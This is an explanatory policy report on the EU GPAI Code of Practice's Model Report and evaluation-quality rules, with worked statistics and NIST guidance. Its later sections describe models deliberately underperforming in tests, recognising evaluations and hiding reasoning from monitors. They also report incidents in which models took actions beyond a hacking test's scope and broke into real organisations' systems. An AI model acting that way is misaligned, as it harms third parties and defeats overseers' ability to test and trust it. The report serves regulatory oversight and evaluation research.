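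The developer must give the Office the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. For example, an American developer might have to redact results on nuclear weapons if the US government had classified those results.

Commitment 7 links the Model Report to placing a model on the market. A developer can therefore use a stronger model in its own research for months before the Office receives a report on it, unless that internal use legally counts as placing the model on the market.

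### The justification for release

Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The justification must include the developer's safety margins, which allow for the possibility that its tests underestimate the risk. These margins must account for the chance that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its ability, and that people get round the safeguards.

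The Code does not set the size of the margin, and the size can decide the outcome. The 400-billion-parameter model scored 55 per cent, and the tier is at 70. Suppose that users of the developer's earlier models found tools and prompts that raised scores by up to ten percentage points. With a ten-point margin, the model stays below the tier at 65 per cent. But a test with 200 tasks also has a sampling error:

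1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence

If the developer adds this to its margin, the total is 72 per cent. It would then have to treat the model as having reached the tier and sell it only to vetted customers. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Both margins allow for ability that the testing missed, and a developer that wants to release the model widely has a reason to prefer the smaller one. Because the developer must report its margin, the Office can at least see the choice and question it.

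The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It might write that the justification fails if new tools raise the scores of comparable models by more than ten points, or if someone publishes a reliable way to bypass the model's refusals. Officials can later check for these specific conditions, and the developer has to update the Model Report if one occurs.

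Finally, the developer must explain how it decided to release the model, including whether governments, outside evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision.

### Test results and methods

Measure 7.3 requires all results of model evaluations that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with descriptions of the tests. The entry for the hacking test might contain:

| Required information | Example entry |
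|---|---|
| Results | The model completed 110 of 200 tasks (55%) |
| How the developer conducted the test | One attempt per task, with a limit of four hours, on computers without access to the developer's own network |
| Tests and tasks | 200 deliberately vulnerable computers, 80 of them modelled on company networks. The developer has not published the tasks |
| Scoring | A program checks whether the model has retrieved a secret code from the target computer |
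| Elicitation | Further training to remove refusals, a command line, web search, and three weeks of work on the prompts |
| Comparison with people | Security professionals completed 64% of the tasks, with eight hours for each |
| Comparison across versions | 55% with refusals removed, 51% for a version for vetted security firms, 6% for the version on general sale |
| Comparison across test settings | 55% with web search, 41% without it |

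This is much more informative than the percentage alone. Elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability, is especially important because a weak effort produces a reassuringly low score. If the developer had tested the model only without web search, it would have reported 41 per cent. An appendix to the chapter sets quality rules for elicitation and testing in general.

The human baseline helps officials interpret the score. A score of 55 per cent is fairly close to human performance if professionals score 64 per cent, but far below it if they score 99. The Code requires this comparison only "where applicable". The two figures in the table are not strictly comparable, because the professionals had twice as long.

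The word "all" should prevent a developer from reporting only its most favourable run, but the developer decides which results are relevant. If an earlier version of the prompt had scored 61 per cent, the developer could hardly call that result irrelevant, since it is closer to the tier, but the Office might not know about the run.

The Code does not prescribe a template, so another developer could report its hacking tests under different headings, with different tasks and time limits, and still follow Measure 7.3.

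### Risk with and without safeguards

The developer must also compare the systemic risk with its safeguards in place to the risk when the model is fully elicited. In the example, refusals and filters reduce the success rate from 55 to 6 per cent. The case for a general release therefore depends mostly on the safeguards, because someone who bypasses them has a model that can complete more than half the tasks.

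If the developer reported only the 6 per cent, officials could not tell a weak model from a strong one that usually refuses. A low score from a weak model is more reassuring, because it has little ability for an attacker to unlock. If the developer reported only the 55 per cent, officials would not know whether the safeguards worked in ordinary use.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for reporting results both with and without safeguards. Its case study covers four older models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' underlying ability with WMDP-Chem, a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that are mild enough not to trigger safety filters. They combined these results with the models' rate of compliance with harmful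 requests, using thresholds they call arbitrary. The study is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous those four models are, but it illustrates why the comparison has to come from the developer, which can test the version without safeguards directly.

### Intended behaviour, security and future plans

Under Measure 7.1, the Model Report must describe the model's design, training, capabilities and tendencies, and how it differs from the developer's other models. It must also cover the different versions and how people use them, including to develop, oversee or test other models.

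The developer must also specify how it intends the model to behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* calls this description a "model spec". It covers the principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority when they conflict, and the topics on which it should refuse. The developer must also provide the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user types anything. Officials can compare these intentions with the test transcripts. For example, if the model is meant to refuse to attack real companies' computers, a transcript of the released version agreeing to do so shows that it does not behave as intended.

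Measure 7.3 also covers the reasoning behind the test programme. The developer describes how it identified risks, what it assumed about the model's use, and how it thinks harm could occur. It then estimates each risk, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It must also explain what access and resources its test teams had, describe its safeguards and their limitations, and state which attackers it aims to stop from stealing the model.

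The developer must also outline the techniques it plans to use over the next six months to develop the model further, how later models may differ, and what new safeguards it intends to add. Measure 7.5 also requires it to report developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a far more efficient model design or a way to train large models across many distant computers. The measure also covers any decline in how well people can understand the model's written reasoning, because developers and officials may use that reasoning to monitor the model.

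### Five samples from each evaluation

The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the hacking test, a sample is the transcript of one run, with the model's commands and the computer's responses.

Officials can use samples to check whether a score reflects the model's ability. A transcript might show that the model failed only because a tool crashed. If this happened in 40 of the 200 runs, the model succeeded in 110 of the other 160, or 69 per cent. That score almost reaches the tier even without a safety margin.

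If a share p of the transcripts contains a fault, the chance of finding at least one faulty transcript among n random samples is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The crashed tool affects 20 per cent of the transcripts, so the chance that five samples include at least one affected transcript is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. For a fault in 2 per cent of the transcripts, the chance is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 per cent.

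| Share of transcripts with the fault | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 149 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |

The formula assumes many more transcripts than samples, but the hacking test has only 200 transcripts. If four of them are faulty, 105 samples are enough for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty transcript.

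Five samples are therefore useful for showing officials what the test looks like and for finding common faults, but they are likely to miss rare behaviour, which can be the most worrying kind. If the model tried to attack a computer outside the test in four runs, five samples would probably include none of those runs.

The Code partly makes up for this. The developer must add any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, which would include these four, but the developer has to notice them first. The Office can also ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples, and the table is a rough guide to how many it should request. A fault that runs through many tests is easier to find. With five samples from each of 30 evaluations, the Office would have 150 transcripts and about a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects 2 per cent of runs in every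 test.

All these calculations are valid only if the samples are random. The developer draws the samples, and the Code does not specify how. If officials doubted the selection, they could ask for further runs and choose the run numbers themselves.

### When the developer must update the Model Report

The developer must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for releasing the model. Examples in Measure 7.6 include a serious incident, a near miss, a change in how people use the model, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the earlier results.

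The deadline for updating the Model Report depends on what prompted the update. If the developer deliberately changes the model, for example by letting it run 50 copies of itself in parallel, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before it releases the change. If it learns that outsiders have found a way past the model's refusals, it should finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time". In either case, the Office must have the updated report within five business days of the developer's final internal approval. Each update includes a version number, a date and a list of changes with the reasons for them.

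For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also provide an update at least every six months. Any one of three exceptions is enough to release it from this duty:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies, and the tools and other resources available to it have not changed since the last version.
- The signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk that the signatory has identified.

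The first exception does not let a developer ignore outside events. If a new testing method shows that an unchanged model can complete 75 per cent of the hacking tasks, the developer still has to update the Model Report under the general rule.

A six-month update requires a full new risk assessment, although the developer can reuse any parts that are still appropriate.

### Records kept for later requests

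The AI Office can also request the more detailed records that signatories keep for ten years under Measure 10.1. For the model in the example, that means until March 2037. These records describe the evaluations and the model's architecture, integration into AI systems and safeguards.

If officials asked why the safety margin was ten points and not 17, the developer's records of its key decisions should contain the answer. The ten-year rule comes before the provision on those records, and the Code sets no separate period for them.

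Measure 10.1 also does not explicitly require the developer to keep every test transcript. The developer needs the transcripts for as long as the Office may ask for more samples, but the Code does not specify how long that is. If the developer deleted them after a year, it would have to rerun the test to produce new samples, and the results might differ.

### Small firms and "similarly safe" models

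Small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps may include less detail in the Model Report to the extent their size and capacity require, but they must still cover every item. A small firm might describe its hacking test in one page where a large company writes ten. This makes complying with the Code affordable for more companies. However, the danger from a model does not depend on how many people its developer employs, and officials may receive the least information about the firms with the fewest safety staff.

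The Code's other relief depends on the model. Suppose that the developer trains a cheaper model with 300 billion parameters, which is still above the threshold. It can treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it compares it with a safe reference model and three conditions hold:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
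- The new model scores no higher on any relevant light-weight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in risk.

The 400-billion-parameter model can be the reference because it has gone through the full assessment, its developer found its risks acceptable, and the Office has its Model Report. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer would need all the information a full assessment requires, including the model's parameters.

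If the cheaper model completes 52 per cent of the 200 hacking tasks, its true success rate could be as high as 59 per cent. It could therefore be the stronger of the two models even though it appears to pass the benchmark test for cyberattacks. The developer must allow for such errors with a wide safety margin. Using 5,000 tasks would reduce the error from about seven percentage points to 1.4. The developer must also compare the models separately for each risk, because a model that is no better at hacking but knows more about dangerous chemistry could qualify for the cyberattack risk but not for the chemical one.

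The developer still has to file a Model Report on the cheaper model and show in it that both models meet the criteria. The developer does not need outside evaluators for a risk that the exemption covers, and may not have to publish a summary. If the reference model later loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

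Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as references, even though the Office never received a Model Report on them. The developer must know the older model well enough and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. This spares developers new paperwork for models that add little to existing risks, but the comparison may start from a model whose risks nobody has assessed under the Code.

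### What is known about the reports filed so far

There appears to be no public count of the Model Reports that signatories have filed since August 2025, and the Code does not require signatories to announce their filings. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Such an account describes the company's approach but cannot show how complete its Model Reports are.

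Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its work on model testing. Whistleblowers could be valuable because an employee may know about a test run that the company left out of its Model Report.

The Office also needs staff to read what it receives. Days before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the Office's AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. They also called for higher pay for technical staff and faster recruitment, and cited the UK's AI Security Institute as a model.

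### Burden and trade secrets

Filing a Model Report takes considerable work, especially for a developer with several models that each need regular updates. The chairs worried about how many companies would have to file. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only five to 15 providers, but they noted estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the computation threshold within a few years. A developer could then have to file on a model far behind the best ones, and the extra paperwork would leave the Office less time for the models that matter most. The chairs urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than computation, or give providers a quick way to contest the classification.

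Besides the exemptions, the Code reduces the work of reporting by letting signatories refer to information they have already sent to the Office, and cover several models in one Model Report if they cannot explain their risk management for one without the others. The European Commission also promises signatories a lighter administrative burden than they would face if they proved compliance by other methods. That promise does not address the objection that the EU should require less reporting in the first place.

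Companies also have reason to worry about leaks. Competitors would be interested in a developer's plans for the next six months and any new model design, and attackers in the limitations of its safeguards. The AI Act requires the Office to keep the information confidential, and developers can send it through a secure channel. These protections lower the risk of a leak, but they also mean that no one outside the company except officials can read the full Model Report unless the company chooses to share it.

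### Vagueness and self-judgement

Other critics think that providers have too much freedom, since they set the tiers, run most of the tests and decide whether the risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives evidence that this freedom can lead to vague commitments. Some tiers relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Most providers used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry.

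A Framework of this kind would not satisfy the Code, which requires measurable tiers for the four risks that every signatory must assess. If the developer in the example had set its hacking tier at "severe help to attackers" instead of 70 per cent, no score could show whether the model had reached it. But the requirement does not set the level of the tier, so the developer could still have chosen 90 per cent.

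Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office needs evidence beyond technical findings. Developers also choose what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and she objects that nobody compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her objection is overstated for signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria in the Framework and explain in the Model Report how they decided to release the model. The objection applies better to the decision to stop testing. Unless the Office asked, the developer in the example could describe three weeks of work on its prompts without explaining why it did not spend a fourth.

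Officials may be unable to compare providers' results even when each provider explains its choices well. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* noted that methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between providers. If one provider compared novices using its model with novices using only a search engine, and another compared its model's answers with those of experts, officials could not tell which model gives a would-be attacker more help. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with dangerous biology. It also recommends that providers name the response that each capability threshold will trigger, and that they assess trusted access programmes, in which selected users get a version with fewer restrictions.

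Standard formats could also lead developers to put less effort into new tests that do not fit them. The Code encourages better methods, and its drafters allowed for alternatives that achieve equal or better safety. A common format for the basic facts, such as the number of attempts and the comparison group, would still allow those alternatives.

According to GovAI, some of its recommendations depend on new guidance from the Office or a revised Code. The chairs had expected the chapter to need regular changes and proposed a review at fixed intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuous guidance from the Office in between. On a two-year schedule, the first review would be due in mid-2027.

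## How good the evaluation must be, and the part of outside evaluators

Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter sets a quality standard for evaluations, because even a Model Report with every result the Code requires can be of little use to the AI Office if the tests were poor. The standard covers the evaluations in the full risk assessment, both before release and for later updates, but not the light automated tests that developers run during training.

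When the Code came out, many companies fell well short of this standard. In July 2025 CSET cited a review that found fewer than half of the firms reported substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism, and those tests appeared to lack validity.

### Validity and reproducibility

The European Commission's text requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means a result is as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting, with no faults in the method that could undermine it. A developer might show this with a large enough sample, repeated runs, a close reading of transcripts, and a description of the test environment.

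Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a failure of this kind. In hacking tests built by an outside partner, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and in four cases they broke into real organisations' systems. A score from such a test is unreliable because the model had resources that the test's description ruled out.

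Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Later, while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which led it to the fourth incident, by then seven months old. If Anthropic had kept only the scores and the setup notes, it would have had no way to find these incidents.

External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) give Meta's testing of Llama 3 as a counterexample. Meta tested how readily the model complied with harmful requests, but did not account for users' ability to remove its safeguards cheaply with further training. The Code suggests that developers document how the test differs from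 real conditions. An entry such as "we tested only the version with safeguards, and users can download and retrain the model" would have exposed the gap.

Reproducibility means that the same data, code, methods and conditions give consistent results, so others can check them. Suppose officials reran the hacking test from the earlier example and the model completed 88 of the 200 tasks instead of 110. The cause might be the harness, OpenAI's term for the software that gives the model tools and keeps track of its work. OpenAI warns that the harness can change how well a system uses tools or recovers from mistakes. If the developer had recorded only "command line and web search", nobody could tell whether the model or the harness caused the difference. With the original code, software versions and computing limits, officials could repeat the test properly.

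The Code lists these records as examples of how to show rigour but does not require any particular one. Paskov and colleagues give more specific advice. They suggest stating sample sizes, random seeds and statistical power, providing evidence that the test data did not leak into training, and listing the hardware, operating system and software libraries. For red-teaming, they also suggest recording how the developer found and vetted its experts and how long the experts had access to the model.

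RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices for benchmarks and for human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. It groups them by stage into design, implementation, execution and documentation. A developer that organised its hacking test this way might define success during design, check that every target computer works during implementation, log crashed runs during execution, and report any departures from the plan during documentation.

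In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering an evaluation plan before the test begins. Two of them work at the AI Office, but the protocol is a research proposal, and the Code does not require registration. A registered plan would make it harder for a developer to leave out an inconvenient run.

### Bringing out the model's full ability

Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes the risk that testers fail to bring out the model's full ability and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by underperforming on purpose. The techniques it mentions include giving the model more computing time and better tools, training it further, and refining the prompts.

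The developer must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. It identifies these people in its own risk scenarios, so a developer whose scenarios include only amateur hackers can run a weaker test. The Code describes a stronger group, comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but it does so for the separate purpose of protecting models from theft. If the developer in the example expected such a group to misuse its model, it would have trouble justifying only three weeks of work on the prompts.

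Elicitation must also match the model's expected use, including products the developer is considering and known uses of similar models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that this covers abilities that appear when someone builds the model into a larger system. For example, a four-hour limit per task would be too short for a model the developer plans to sell as an agent that works for ten hours at a time.

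For the hacking test, the developer's record of its elicitation might look like this:

| Requirement | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Match misuse actors | We assume five skilled criminals with two months and €200,000. Our testers had the same tools and a larger computing budget |
| Match expected use | Customers will run the model for up to ten hours, so we repeated 40 tasks with that limit |
| Avoid missing abilities | Successive rounds of work on the prompts gave 46, 52, 54 and 55 per cent |
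| Reduce the risk of deliberate underperformance | Scores before and after further training on similar tasks, and a review of 50 failed runs |
| Justify the methods | Comparison with two published methods on the same tasks, and reasons for rejecting a third |

The series of scores is useful because it shows that the last round added only one point. If it had added six, the developer would probably have stopped too early. Any record of deliberate underperformance will be incomplete, because a deliberate failure may look the same as an inability to do the task.

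Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reported elicitation practices with the Code's rule. The practices it noted include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in hacking tests.

Under Appendix 3.3, developers must also test their safeguards, and test them more thoroughly the more the release decision depends on them. In the example, safeguards cut the success rate from 55 to 6 per cent, so the developer would need strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand determined attackers.

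### Staff, access and time

Evaluation teams must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are evaluating. The Code's indicators of this expertise are a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed a test for the risk that is either published and peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years of relevant work.

The teams must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need background information such as the system prompt and earlier test results, enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower the score.

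For most risks and methods, the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. A developer could therefore justify a shorter period for a familiar test and might need a longer one for a new method. Outsiders cannot easily compare the testing periods for recent models with this figure, because no common reporting standard covers testing time. The AI Office is better placed to do so because it can check the resources described in each Model Report.

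### When outsiders must test the model

Developers must have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, but could not appoint one.

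The second exception could tempt a developer to offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. But the developer must justify using it in the Model Report, and must treat the missing outside test as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. With a ten-point safety margin, the model in the example was only five points below its hacking tier, so a modest extra allowance for that uncertainty could change the decision.

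The search also takes time. For a release on 1 March 2027, evaluators who need 20 business days must start by 1 February. If the developer first runs a 20-day public call, it must open the call by 4 January, the day it notified the Commission about the model. Even this schedule leaves no time to negotiate contracts, write up the findings or fix any problems.

Qualified evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and good information security. Those who need access to trade secrets must agree to protect them. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without permission, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare later models for the same questions.

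Evaluators must also be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, and free from its control in reaching conclusions. The Code does not forbid developers from paying evaluators, nor does it specify how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer before the evaluator counts as financially dependent.

### Outside reports and the right to publish

Under Measure 7.4, the developer includes any available reports from these evaluators in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control of the publication of their findings, and including a report does not mean that the developer endorses it. The developer must also explain its choice of evaluator. The evaluators can tell the Office directly what access and resources they had, including any shortcomings. However, the Code does not explicitly require an evaluator to write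 a report, so a contract that asks only for a briefing could leave the Office with little written information about the findings.

Contracts can also limit what the public learns. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact their review for METR. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They assessed a company report and did not test a model, so their review was not an external evaluation under Appendix 3. The same veto over an external evaluation would be hard to reconcile with Measure 7.4. The reviewers expect different terms for future work.

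Measure 3.5 provides stronger protection once a model is on the market. The developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and to any written reasoning. It must also publish its criteria for selecting the evaluators. The measure has the same exception for "similarly safe or safer" models.

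The developer may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure may not let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. If an evaluator reports a way to bypass the model's refusals on 1 June 2027, the developer can normally hold back publication until 13 July. This limit appears only in the measure on monitoring after release, so evaluators who test a model before release would be wise to put a similar limit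 in their contracts.

### "State of the art" without a pass mark

The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. A developer therefore cannot defend a weak test just by showing that its competitors use the same one. The standard also rises as the field advances, without amendments to the Code. Simpler methods are enough if they conclusively rule out the risk, as they might for a model that fails even the easiest hacking tasks.

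The disadvantage is that a developer cannot know in advance whether its test is good enough. Suppose a developer runs one copy of the model at a time, and the AI Office objects that a recent paper obtained much higher scores with 20 copies working together. The developer might reply that one paper does not establish the forefront of research. The Code has no list of accepted methods to settle the argument, and a competitor may be keeping the best methods secret.

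Paskov and colleagues proposed that a group of independent researchers, attached to one of the AI Act's advisory bodies, maintain and update evaluation standards. They warned that rigid standards could hold back better methods. A dated list of methods that the group considered adequate would reduce the uncertainty, as long as the group revised it often. The list would not provide a pass mark, because each developer sets its own risk tiers.

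### When the model suspects a test

Even a careful test can be hard to interpret if the model recognises it. In one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be in an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If the model behaved well in those runs, evaluators cannot tell from the record alone whether it would do the same when it did not suspect a test. The figure does not mean that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result.

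If a developer runs a test of this kind 1,000 times and sees no bad behaviour, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate under test conditions is below about 0.3 per cent. If the model's output mentioned a possible test in 960 of those runs, the other 40 alone would support only an upper bound of about 7 per cent at the same confidence level.

Even those 40 runs are uncertain evidence, because a model may suspect a test without writing this down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. The Code lists readable reasoning as one way to show internal validity, but this evidence becomes weaker as models need to write less.

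Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of an AISI hacking test in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in replications the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. A model that wrongly concludes that real people are simulated could make the same mistake in ordinary use.

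Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test was the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A Model Report with only the improved results would not help officials decide which explanation is right.

Anthropic has tried to measure the problem with tools that examine a model's internal state. For Mythos 5.2, it found that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. The 43 per cent is not comparable with AISI's 96 per cent, which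 comes from a different test and counts runs in which the model's suspicion may have had no effect.

The Code treats a model's ability to recognise an evaluation as a possible source of systemic risk, but it does not explicitly require developers to report how often this happens. A useful entry would give the rate, the method of detection, and any difference in behaviour between more and less realistic versions of the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes. A signatory with the same doubt would have to allow for it in its safety margin, but the Code provides no method for deciding by how much.

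## NIST guidance on planning, running and reporting evaluations

The EU's Code of Practice requires rigorous evaluations but leaves the methods largely to developers. NIST, the US measurement agency, offers more detailed, voluntary advice on choosing a test, running it, calculating the uncertainty of the result and writing it up.

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (SI), according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISI, the NIST center that tests advanced models, is now CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes it as industry's main contact in the federal government for testing commercial systems. The center issued its main evaluation guidance under the old name. NIST (2026)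 has also put recent drafts, including a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, in a new series, SP 2400.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-1 | AI Risk Management Framework | Published January 2023 |
| AI 600-1 | Generative AI Profile | Published July 2024 |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark evaluations | Draft, January 2026 |
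| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Published February 2026 |
| AI 300-1 | Public documentation of models and datasets | Draft, July 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | TEVV-Athlon, a method for designing assessments | Draft, August 2026 |
| No number yet | Proposed standard on testing and evaluation | Outline, 2025 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring how much AI helps people with a task | Draft, November 2026 |

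### The AI Risk Management Framework

The framework, which NIST published in January 2023, organises an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Evaluations belong mainly to Measure. Several of its items call for documentation:

| Item | What the organisation documents |
|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Risks that it will not or cannot measure |
| Measure 2.1 | Test sets, metrics and details of the tools it used |
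| Measure 2.3 | Measures of performance in conditions similar to those of actual use |
| Measure 2.5 | Limits on how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development |
| Measure 2.11 | Results of evaluating fairness and bias |
| Measure 2.13 | How well its metrics and testing processes work |

Measure 1.1 is unusual in calling for a record of what the tests left out. The EU's list of contents for the technical file has no exact equivalent to this. The CV-screening firm from the earlier examples could write that it cannot measure how well rejected applicants would have done the job, because no employer hired them.

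The framework does not specify a format or level of detail, so a firm could write either one paragraph or 50 pages about its test set and say that it had followed Measure 2.1.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. That revision could affect the item on fairness but has little to do with the items on test sets and metrics. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency updated in September 2026, still lists the framework, along with a concept note for a version adapted to critical infrastructure.

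Two later documents applied the framework's approach to newer models. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 describes 12 risks, such as false answers that sound confident, and links about 200 suggested actions to the framework's items. The second draft of AI 800-1, on NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page, advises developers on managing the risk that people will deliberately misuse their models. The center took comments on it until March 2025.

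### Planning and running a benchmark evaluation

AI 800-2 is much more specific and covers automated benchmarks, in which a program gives a model a set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. It does not appear to have published a final version by December. The draft covers language models and agents and is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations.

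The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 has three parts, which cover planning, running and reporting evaluations in that order. Researchers at Princeton University reviewed the draft practice by practice in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

In the first part, evaluators define their objective and choose a benchmark that fits it. The objective affects which number they should report. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a particular computer on each attempt. A customer who wants to know how the model usually performs needs the figure of 20 per cent. A regulator worried about a patient attacker needs the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts:

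1 − 0.8^10 = 89 per cent

NIST describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice and notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on a model's best or worst results.

The second part covers running the test. The draft lists four principles for designing the procedure: comparability, external validity, cost control and getting the best performance out of the model. These can conflict. Using the same prompt for every model makes them easier to compare, but tailoring the prompt to each model may bring out more of its ability. The draft therefore recommends documenting the settings, including the number of attempts at each task. It also covers sensitivity to prompt wording, tracking results over time and finding bugs in the test.

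In the third part, evaluators analyse and report the results. They estimate the uncertainty, share details of the test, and consider giving results for individual tasks as well as the overall score. The guidance lists releasing transcripts as another emerging practice.

Practice 3.3 asks evaluators to report qualified claims, which state the conditions and limits of a result. The developer from the earlier hacking example could claim that its larger model "can break into company networks". A qualified claim would be longer:

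> With web search and a four-hour limit, the model completed 55 per cent of 200 hacking tasks in one attempt each. Nobody was defending the target computers, so the result does not show how the model would perform against a company with a security team.

A reader of the second version knows that the test leaves open the question that matters most to many companies.

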